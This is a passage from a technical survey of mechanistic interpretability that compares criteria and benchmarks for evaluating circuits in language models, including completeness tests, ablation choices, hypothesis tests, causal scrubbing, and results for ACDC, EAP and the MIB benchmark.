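A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two backup paths, P and Q, and either one is enough to give $F=3.0$. A circuit that contains only P scores 3.0, exactly like the model. But if we remove P from both, the circuit drops to 0 while the model still scores 3.0 through Q. To catch this, the completeness criterion requires the incompleteness score

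$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, where $C\setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$ and $M\setminus K$ is the model without $K$.

| Circuit | Removed ($K$) | Circuit's score | Model's score | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Nothing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| P | P | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| P and Q | P | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| P and Q | P and Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

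Minimality asks whether each part of the circuit matters. Simply removing P from the circuit with both paths has no effect, which would make P look useless. Wang and colleagues therefore let the researcher remove some other set $K$ first. A component $v$ passes if there is any $K$ for which

$$\big|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

is large. With $K=\{\text{Q}\}$, removing P takes the score from 3.0 to 0, so P passes. A component that does nothing fails whatever else the researcher removes.

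### How the IOI circuit scored

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues chose $K$ in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each class of heads as a whole, and ran a greedy search that built $K$ one head at a time to maximise the incompleteness.

Random subsets and whole classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. One of these subsets contained two Name Movers, two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token. Wang and colleagues couldn't say what such mixtures had in common, so they don't know what the circuit is missing.

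A search for the worst case will find higher scores than a random sample, but the criterion covers every subset, so the circuit still fails it as written.

Wang and colleagues' comparison with a simpler circuit is a good argument against relying on faithfulness alone. The simpler circuit left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers, along with a few less clear-cut heads. It was more faithful than their proposed circuit, with a gap to the full model of 0.1 rather than 0.46. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, because it lacked the model's backups. The greedy search gave both circuits similarly high incompleteness scores, so it didn't distinguish the better circuit from the worse one.

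All 26 heads had some effect in the minimality test, but the size of the effect varied a lot. With the four S-Inhibition Heads removed, the circuit scored 0.24. Putting one of them back raised the score to 1.01, a difference of about 22% of the full model's score. For two of the backup heads, the difference was only 0.04, or about 1%. These figures are generous because the researchers could pick a favourable $K$ for each head.

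### Testing a sparse probe's selection

The same tests work on the neurons that a sparse probe selects, with one adjustment. The selection covers a single layer, so the rest of the model has to run normally while the researcher ablates neurons within that layer. In a made-up example, a probe for subject number selects five neurons, and $F$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms:

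| Neurons left intact in the layer | $F$ |
|---|---|
| All | 3.0 |
| Only the five selected | 2.9 |
| All except the five selected | 2.5 |
| None | 0.5 |

The five neurons score very well on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1. When $K$ is the whole selection, the incompleteness is $|0.5-2.5|=2.0$, so other neurons in the layer can do most of the same job. The researcher should remove the five from the pool, refit the probe, and add the neurons it selects.

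The row with no neurons intact matters because the residual stream can carry information past the layer. If the score in that row were also 2.9, the behaviour would hardly depend on the layer, and any selection, even an empty one, would look faithful and complete.

The roughly 200 agreement neurons that Arora and colleagues identified in Llama 3.1 8B scored well on both faithfulness, tested by keeping only those neurons, and completeness, tested by removing them. A high F1 score does not guarantee either result.

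### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all of its inputs. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, as with paths P and Q. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

To illustrate them, the study adapts Conmy and colleagues' toy model, in which two heads feed one MLP. The original version serves as the OR gate. For AND, the MLP applies $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ to the sum $x$ of the heads' outputs, each of which is 1 when the head is intact and 0 when it is ablated. For ADDER, the MLP applies $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the intact heads output 1 and 1.5. Corrupting one input of an intact model (noising) and restoring one input of a fully corrupted model (denoising) change the MLP's output as follows:

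| Gate | Output with both heads | Drop from corrupting one | Rise from restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising therefore finds all the edges of AND and ADDER gates but can miss edges of OR gates, while denoising finds all the edges of OR and ADDER gates but can miss edges of AND gates. Most circuit searches use noising. With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning keep one edge of an OR gate, as ACDC does with backups, and edge attribution patching (EAP) keeps none.

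The proposed remedy is to run every search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. For ACDC, this means adding the changes in KL divergence from both runs before deciding whether to delete an edge. This increases computation by a constant factor, which is far less than testing combinations of edges would require. Comparing the two resulting circuits also shows which type of gate each edge belongs to. Edges found only with noising belong to AND gates, those found only with denoising belong to OR gates, and those found with both belong to ADDER gates.

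This sorting is only reliable if the two circuits are about the same size. If noising keeps 100 edges and denoising keeps 60, some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger circuit and look like AND edges.

The researchers tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. The tasks were IOI, choosing a later year in sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and choosing between reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" and "herself". For circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined circuit hurt the model's performance more than removing the circuit found by noising alone. The gap was largest for EAP, as expected, because EAP misses OR gates entirely.

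The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, two runs differed on average by about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and 90 fewer with Edge Pruning. This makes sense if part of the variation comes from arbitrary choices between backups.

Faithfulness improved for EAP but hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning. The study therefore describes its contribution as mostly theoretical. But the theory predicts similar faithfulness, because a circuit needs only one edge of each OR gate to reproduce the behaviour.

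"Completeness" has a narrower meaning in this study than in Wang and colleagues' paper. Here it measures the damage from removing the entire circuit, which corresponds to testing only the subset $K=C$. A circuit with just one edge of an AND gate can pass this test because removing that edge breaks the gate, even though the edge can't operate the gate by itself. The removal test therefore needs to be used with a test of faithfulness.

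The gates also matched the roles that Wang and colleagues had given the heads in IOI. AND gates usually combined heads with different roles, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head that an induction head both needed as input. Nearly all OR gates joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-Inhibition Head. I find this match more persuasive than the study's check that removing a single OR edge has little effect, because the noising search had already discarded those edges for that reason.

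### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that $F(C)$ depends heavily on how the researcher disables the rest of the model, as well as on the circuit. All these criteria rest on the assumption that it depends on the circuit alone.

Miller and colleagues first re-examined the 87% score for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they tested it by ablating only the heads outside it. The 26 remaining heads could still pass information through connections outside the circuit, such as those from the previous-token heads directly to the Name Movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated those connections too, the circuit's average logit difference rose to nearly 150% of the full model's, which means the circuit favoured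 the right name too strongly to be a faithful copy of the model.

They also calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. Wang and colleagues had divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's, which can hide large errors on individual prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1.5. Both average 2.75, so Wang and colleagues' method gives 100%. But the circuit recovers 80% on one prompt and 300% on the other, an average of 190%. On IOI, some individual prompts scored above 10,000%, and few were close to 100%.

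Smaller choices also affected the score, which was systematically higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("When John and Mary went to the store, John"). It also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations, and Miller and colleagues needed only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over so few prompts is noisy enough to push the model towards particular wrong names.

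Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model. Its discoverers reported that the circuit chose the right word on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. They had resampled the heads outside the circuit at every position, although the circuit specifies connections at particular positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated all the connections outside the circuit, treating each token position separately, accuracy fell sharply. Replacing the ablated activations with averages instead of resampled values restored much of it.

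The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. It worked when its discoverers replaced the connections outside it with average activations, but its accuracy fell to zero when they used activations from a different athlete's prompt. Ablating the whole model helps to explain the difference. Accuracy is then 33% with averages, the rate for guessing among three sports, and 0% with another athlete's activations, because those promote a wrong sport. The original study was only meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, and its main claim still holds because ablating the circuit destroyed performance with either kind of replacement.

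The way a researcher describes a circuit settles some of these choices. If the circuit is a set of edges, they should ablate edges, and if it specifies token positions, the ablation should respect them. The replacement value is harder to settle because it partly defines the task, so a set of prompts has no single correct circuit until the researcher has chosen that value. With zero ablation, an IOI circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. With averages over similar sentences, the replacement values still carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to include what selects the right name.

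The choice of ablation also affects tests of search methods against known circuits. Conmy and colleagues used zero ablation to define the correct circuits of two models compiled with Tracr, but their three search methods replaced activations with corrupted ones, and the results were fairly weak. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits using corrupted activations and changed two of the methods, subnetwork probing and HISP, to remove edges instead of nodes. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

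In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, then looked for circuits behind simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They set each removed neuron to its average over the general training data. This is more demanding than using its average over prompts for the same task, because the circuit has to supply everything specific to the task. The circuits still performed well alone, and deleting them severely damaged the models. The string circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. But the models were trained to have simple circuits, so these results aren't evidence that a typical language model has circuits that would pass the same tests.

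### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to make the choice of replacement less arbitrary. They point out that replacing an activation deletes information the model needs and can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, when the model has to name an athlete's sport, inserting another athlete's activation makes it confidently wrong, whereas deletion alone would leave it uncertain.

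To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace component $A$ with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(M_{A\leftarrow a}(x),\,M(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $M_{A\leftarrow a}(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far this output is from the normal one. In practice, they start with $a$ at the average activation and improve it by gradient descent.

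Suppose a head's output encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and the prompts are split evenly between the two. Replacing that output with a neutral constant leaves the model with a probability of 0.5 for the right verb, so the loss is $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.69$. Replacing it with the output from a random prompt gives the right verb a probability of 0.9 when the two subjects match in number and 0.1 when they don't. Each case occurs half the time, so the average loss is $-\tfrac12(\ln 0.9+\ln 0.1)\approx 1.20$. Neither replacement contains any information about the current prompt, so the extra 0.51 comes from spoofing.

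No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss than $a^*$. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss with the constant $a$. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, so their losses can't be below the minimum of $g$. Resampling uses randomly chosen values, so its loss is an average of values of $g$, which can't be below the minimum either. The proof doesn't cover matched corrupted prompts, because their activations depend on the original prompt.

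The difference is large in practice. For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The best 1,000-edge circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 88% lower than the best under resampling, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 32% lower than the best under matched corrupted prompts.

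Li and Janson also found that the manual IOI circuit scored much better under optimal ablation, their method. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, while under the other ablations, even smaller circuits had losses about 85% lower than the manual one. They count this in favour of optimal ablation because the manual circuit came from careful study. That argument assumes the manual circuit is nearly right, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to test.

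Optimal ablation is also lenient, because its constants come from prompts for one task and can supply whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name. A researcher who wants the circuit to include that part of the computation needs a different ablation. Optimal ablation is impractical to combine with ACDC, which would need new constants for every candidate circuit.

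### Hypothesis tests for circuits

We can't tell from a faithfulness score of 87% alone whether 87% is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with statistical tests of three properties.

**Equivalence** tests whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour. On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to score higher. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues used, the circuit passes unless there is good evidence that its chance of scoring higher is outside 40% to 60%. The test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that beats the model by 5 logits on half the prompts and loses by 5 on the rest would pass, while one that is 0.01 logits worse on every prompt would fail.

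**Independence** tests whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit. The researcher removes the circuit and checks whether the score that the rest of the model gets on each prompt is still statistically related to the full model's score. Any relation means the remainder keeps some information relevant to the task.

**Minimality** tests whether each edge matters more than an irrelevant one. To measure an irrelevant edge's effect, the researcher many times adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the path's new edges, and records the change. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it doesn't have a clearly larger effect than removing these randomly added edges.

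Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two are from Tracr models, one of which computes the proportion of x's in a sequence and the other reverses a sequence. Another, the Greater-Than circuit, makes GPT-2 small choose a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
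| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that people had built into the models passed every test, which is a useful check on the tests themselves. Both circuits from GPT-2 small, the only model here trained as a general-purpose language model, failed all of them. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, or about half from the Greater-Than circuit, barely changed how faithful the circuit was.

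The failures don't mean that these circuits are arbitrary. In a more forgiving test by Shi and colleagues, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than removing the same number of edges from elsewhere in the model.

A pass means only that the test found no violation. A poor circuit could pass the equivalence or independence test because too few prompts were used, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens. They also used Conmy and colleagues' set-up, which ablates edges using corrupted prompts, so the IOI circuit's test was harder than the one on which it had scored 87%.

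For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the whole model did less damage than removing just the circuit when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit, particularly with corrupted prompts.

### Causal scrubbing

None of these tests checks what the parts of a circuit compute. A circuit with all the right heads could pass even if the description of what each head does were wrong. Causal scrubbing is stricter. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues require a hypothesis to specify what information is present at every part of the model and how the parts combine it.

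Such a hypothesis implies which activations are interchangeable. For example, if a head carries only the subject's number, swapping its outputs between any two sentences with plural subjects should not lower performance. If it does, the head also carries information that the hypothesis left out, such as the identity of the noun.

In causal scrubbing, the researcher makes every replacement the hypothesis permits, throughout the model, and measures how much of the original performance remains. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applied the method to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. The induction tests led to a more refined account of the mechanism.

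Causal scrubbing penalises claims that are too specific more than claims that are too vague. If a researcher claims that a head transmits everything about the sentence, the hypothesis permits no replacements, so the head passes the test automatically. A good result is therefore impressive only when the hypothesis permits many replacements. For the same reason, the method suits a researcher who starts with a definite guess about subject number better than one who has only the unlabelled output of an automatic search.

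## How do the methods compare on the same tests?

The most direct way to compare circuit searches is to run them on behaviours whose circuits researchers have already worked out by hand. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP on five such tasks. IOI and Greater-Than, in which the model picks a later year, use GPT-2 small. A third task uses a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The other two use the Tracr models, one of which computes a proportion while the other reverses a sequence.

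The search was treated as a classification problem, with the edges of the known circuit as positive examples and all other edges as negative ones. Each method produces circuits of many sizes as one setting is varied: the threshold in ACDC, the penalty in subnetwork probing, or the number of components kept in HISP. Plotting the share of positive edges each circuit includes against the share of negative edges it includes gives a curve, and the area under it (the AUC) is 1 for a perfect search.

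The researchers also varied the goal of the search and what they replaced removed activations with. The goal was either a low KL divergence from the full model or a good score on the task, such as a large logit difference on IOI. They replaced each removed activation with either the activation from a corrupted prompt or zero.

| Goal | Replacement | Task | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
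| KL divergence | Corrupted | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| KL divergence | Corrupted | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence | Corrupted | Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Task score | Corrupted | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Task score | Corrupted | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Task score | Corrupted | Python documentation | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
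| Task score | Corrupted | Tracr, proportion | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Task score | Corrupted | Tracr, reversal | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| KL divergence | Zero | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| KL divergence | Zero | Greater-Than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence | Zero | Python documentation | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |

ACDC led on all three language tasks when it used KL divergence and corrupted prompts. It came last on IOI and Greater-Than when it used the task score instead of KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence partly because it recovered the known circuits well, so the top three rows show ACDC at its best.

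Counting edges puts subnetwork probing and HISP at a disadvantage, because they select nodes. But ACDC still led on all three tasks in the top three rows when Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead. On IOI, it scored 0.880, against 0.842 for subnetwork probing and 0.668 for HISP.

The paper's text summarises the results less favourably, with average AUCs over the five tasks of 0.596 for ACDC, 0.692 for subnetwork probing and 0.407 for HISP. Atkinson and Prakash repeat the first two figures in their course notes and call the results relatively poor. However, these averages don't match the paper's detailed scores. HISP never scored below 0.577 in the table above, so no selection of these rows could average 0.407. With corrupted prompts, and KL divergence wherever it applies, the averages are 0.717 for ACDC, 0.657 for subnetwork probing and 0.709 for HISP. With the task score throughout,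 they are 0.580, 0.636 and 0.724. The published averages may come from an earlier set of runs.

Even the recalculated averages heavily weight the Tracr tasks, where scores are low mainly because of the mismatched ablations that Miller and colleagues corrected. ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. On the language tasks alone, with KL divergence and corrupted prompts, the averages are 0.901 for ACDC, 0.855 for subnetwork probing and 0.762 for HISP. ACDC's lead on these tasks is real, but it depends on the choice of goal and replacement.

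An AUC near 0.2 also doesn't have its usual meaning of "worse than guessing", because Conmy and colleagues filled in the curve pessimistically where they had no circuit of a particular size. Under this rule, a search that returned only a random half of the edges would score 0.25 instead of 0.5.

But a method with a high AUC can still make many mistakes. The IOI circuit has 1,041 of roughly 32,000 edges. A search that found 80% of the circuit's edges and wrongly included 5% of the others would look good on the ROC curve, yet about two thirds of the edges it returned would be wrong.

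### A single good circuit

In the paper's best-known result, ACDC selected 68 of GPT-2 small's edges for Greater-Than, all of which earlier manual work had found. The 68 edges cover all five types of component in the manual circuit. But Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it.

This run also used the task score as its goal. With that goal, ACDC scored 0.461 over all thresholds, the worst of the three methods. One threshold happened to give a very clean circuit, but a researcher studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to help her find that threshold.

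On IOI, the goal also determined whether ACDC found the Negative Name Movers. It found them with KL divergence when the threshold was low enough, but missed them at every threshold with the logit difference. This isn't surprising, since removing one of these heads raises the logit difference.

### Problems with the known circuits

All these scores depend on the manual circuits being right. The IOI study described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next to get a list of edges. For Greater-Than, they left out most of the early connections that the original circuit allowed, because these would have made up more than half of the edges. They acknowledge that the manual circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

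The manual study of the Python documentation task tested a set of heads but only suggested which connections between them were important, because the researchers had no software for removing individual edges. Conmy and colleagues tested those connections and compared the result with several circuits from ACDC. A positive logit difference means the circuit favours the right variable name.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
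|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Manual circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Manual heads with all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, KL divergence, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The earlier researchers' manual circuit, which the benchmark treats as the correct answer, favours the wrong variable names. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles it and fails in the same way. The two larger ACDC circuits behave much more like the model, but each contains many edges that the benchmark counts as errors. ACDC's AUC of 0.982 on this task therefore measures how well it recovers the manual circuit, not how faithful its circuits are to the model.

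### Finding circuits in a scrambled model

Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that needs no known circuit. They used a two-layer model with 16 attention heads and 305 edges, and measured how well circuits of different sizes could do induction, scoring them by the negative log-probability of the correct token on test prompts. Above about 20 edges, ACDC did slightly better than the other methods for a given number of edges. Part of this lead may come from the favourable order in which ACDC tested the heads.

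They then repeated the searches on "reset networks", which they made by shuffling the weights inside each layer's query, key and value matrices. Shuffling ruins the model's ability to do induction but keeps its activations at about the same size. They used each method to search the scrambled model for a subgraph that imitates the original, trained model. A good method should fail to find one, because the scrambled model can't do induction.

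If a method gets the loss down to 3.0 on the trained model and 3.2 on the scrambled one, most of its success must come from the search finding a combination of parts that happens to give the right output. If the loss on the scrambled model stays at 8 instead, the circuit in the trained model is much more likely to reflect something the model learned.

All three methods did clearly better on the trained model. But subnetwork probing and HISP also made progress on the scrambled model when they replaced activations with zeros, and subnetwork probing did so to some extent with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are "somewhat more prone" to finding circuits that don't exist. Atkinson and Prakash go further, saying the two methods seem to find such circuits and ACDC doesn't.

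It makes sense that a learned mask would have this weakness, because gradient descent adjusts all the mask's switches together to produce the desired output, and masks over random weights can learn simple tasks. ACDC only removes edges one at a time, which gives it less freedom to build something new. But the test covers one behaviour in one tiny model, so it is stronger evidence that researchers need this control than that they can skip it with ACDC.

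### Choosing heads by contrast

ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP select components by their estimated effect on the output, whereas a sparse probe selects components whose activations differ between two classes of input. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) compares a method of the second kind with all three.

They prepared 250 positive and 250 negative prompts for each of the three language tasks. A positive prompt requires the circuit, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A negative one is similar but has no right answer, for instance because a third person gives the drink. The method then works as follows:

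1. Record the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small on every prompt, averaged over the token positions.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on ten prompts, five of each kind. It has only 200 features for vectors of 768 numbers, so it compresses the outputs instead of expanding them.
3. For each head and prompt, keep only the number of the most active feature. This number is the head's "code".
4. Score each head by the share of its codes that appear only on positive prompts, and select the heads that exceed a threshold.

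If $P_h$ is the set of codes that head $h$ produces on positive prompts and $N_h$ the set on negative ones, the score is

$$u_h=\frac{|P_h\setminus N_h|}{|P_h\cup N_h|}.$$

Suppose a head produces the codes 17, 42 and 8 on positive prompts, and 5 and 8 on negative ones. Two of the four different codes, 17 and 42, appear only on positive prompts, so the head scores 0.5. A head that produces the same codes on both kinds of prompt scores 0.

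The method is fast because it doesn't remove or patch any part of the model. Training the autoencoder and trying every threshold typically take less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. The method also doesn't need a measure of task performance, which may be why it found the Negative Name Movers, heads that push against the right answer but can still have distinctive codes.

O'Neill and Bui report higher AUCs for their method than for ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP on every task, except that ACDC did better on the Python task when they scored edges. However, they averaged each of the other methods' results over the two goals, KL divergence and the task score. Averaging Conmy and colleagues' figures for corrupted prompts in this way would lower ACDC's edge score from 0.869 to 0.729 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.657 on Greater-Than. Conmy and colleagues advise using only KL divergence, so the comparison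 makes ACDC look worse than it would if used as they advise.

The edge comparison also has a problem because O'Neill and Bui's edge method again ranks heads rather than finding the individual connections between them. They count pairs of codes that two heads produce together on positive prompts but never on negative ones, keep the top half of the head pairs, and then count how often each head appears among them.

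They also tested whether the selected heads could perform the tasks. They kept 40 heads, replaced the outputs of the rest with corrupted ones, and compared the result with the manual circuit and with 40 random heads from outside their selection.

| Heads left intact | IOI: logit difference | Greater-Than: probability difference |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.55 | 77.0% |
| Manual circuit (26) | 4.11 | 71.3% |
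| Selected by codes (40) | 3.62 | 76.5% |
| Random others (40) | −2.23 | −37.9% |

The selected heads come very close to the full model on both tasks. But O'Neill and Bui picked the threshold that best matched the known circuit, and a new behaviour wouldn't have a known circuit to match. At least 14 of the 40 heads are outside the 26-head IOI circuit. On Greater-Than, the manual study attributes the comparison of years to late MLP layers. This method doesn't search those layers, and they ran normally in the test.

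In a separate comparison, they added heads in order of score and measured how much of the full model's performance returned. Their circuits did at least as well as those from edge attribution patching (EAP) at every threshold. This is encouraging for contrast-based selection, since EAP uses gradients of the output and their method doesn't use the output at all.

Like other kinds of probing, the method can pick out components that the model doesn't use for the task. For example, any head whose output reflects the repeated "John" could have codes that appear only on positive prompts, even if the model doesn't use that head to choose "Mary". Unlike a k-sparse probe, the method fits no classifier to the labels, and it chooses heads rather than neurons.

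### A shared benchmark

By 2025, researchers had many more search methods, and most papers tested them in their own way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed corrupted inputs and a private test set. Its four tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public ones, so a search can't succeed by fitting particular names.

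One track of the benchmark compares circuit searches. For a circuit $C$, Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$f(C)=\frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Each method has to provide circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

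$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better, even if they outperform the model. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' performance is from the model's in either direction, so lower is better. Suppose one method has $f=1.5$ over half the range of sizes and 1 over the rest, while another has $f=0.5$ over half and 1 over the rest. Both have a CMD of 0.25, but their CPRs are 1.25 and 0.75. Separate scores make sense because some researchers want the components that help with a task and others want everything that affects it, including components such as the Negative Name Movers.

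The main results don't include ACDC, but they include several methods that resemble the three from 2023. Exact edge patching measures the effect of each edge separately, whereas ACDC removes edges cumulatively. Like subnetwork probing, Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling learns a mask, but over edges. Node attribution patching is almost the same as the adapted HISP score, apart from the absolute value and the normalisation within layers. The table gives CMD for three tests on which Mueller and colleagues could run all of these methods.

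| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG, the version of EAP with integrated gradients, did best on average over the whole benchmark. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, which is surprising because EAP only approximates the same effects. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also tests each edge with all the others intact, so it can misjudge what happens when many edges are removed together. But the learned mask does consider edges together, and it didn't come first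 either.

The benchmark's measure of size puts node attribution patching at a disadvantage, because keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, even if only a few matter. This is reasonable if the goal is to find connections, but it doesn't show that node methods are useless to a researcher who only wants a short list of heads.

CMD also gives little information about small circuits, because it weights every part of the range from 0 to 100% of the edges equally. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 1% of the edges or fewer and match the model perfectly at 2% or more would have a CMD of about 0.015, better than almost every score in the table. In a model with 32,000 edges, 1% is 320 edges, far more than the 68 that ACDC found for Greater-Than. Faithfulness at particular sizes is more useful to a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to read.

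Mueller and colleagues added one test with a known answer. They followed InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues (2024), and trained a model to contain a particular circuit for IOI. They knew which edges belonged to the circuit, so they could calculate an AUC without relying on a manual study. EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81, the learned mask 0.74, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG with blended inputs 0.71. Exact edge patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random edges, although it had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small.

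### Combining searches

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) invited other researchers to compete on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports the results.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing search methods. Their best entry averages the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, which starts from the results of one of the EAP-IG versions. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over all circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right name about 2.4 times as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits are useful for finding components that help with the task, but they don't reproduce the full model's behaviour closely.

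Nikankin and colleagues found that EAP-IG can give the same edge a positive score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another. They recalculated the scores on many resamples and dropped the edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for edges with positive scores and chose the edges jointly instead of greedily. On eight of nine tests, their CMD was within 0.03 of the best baseline that Arad and colleagues list. On the ninth, multiple choice in Llama 3.1 8B, their CMD was 0.45 and the best baseline's was 0.09.

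A third entry, from Brunello and colleagues, scores complete paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. It had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen, close to the score for random edges. IOI in GPT-2 small is the most common test in this field, but a method that does well on it may do badly on another model.

### Testing a named variable

The benchmark's other track is closer to hypothesis-driven probing. The researcher names an intermediate variable and says which part of an activation vector holds it. Mueller and colleagues test the claim with interchange interventions, which copy that part of the vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

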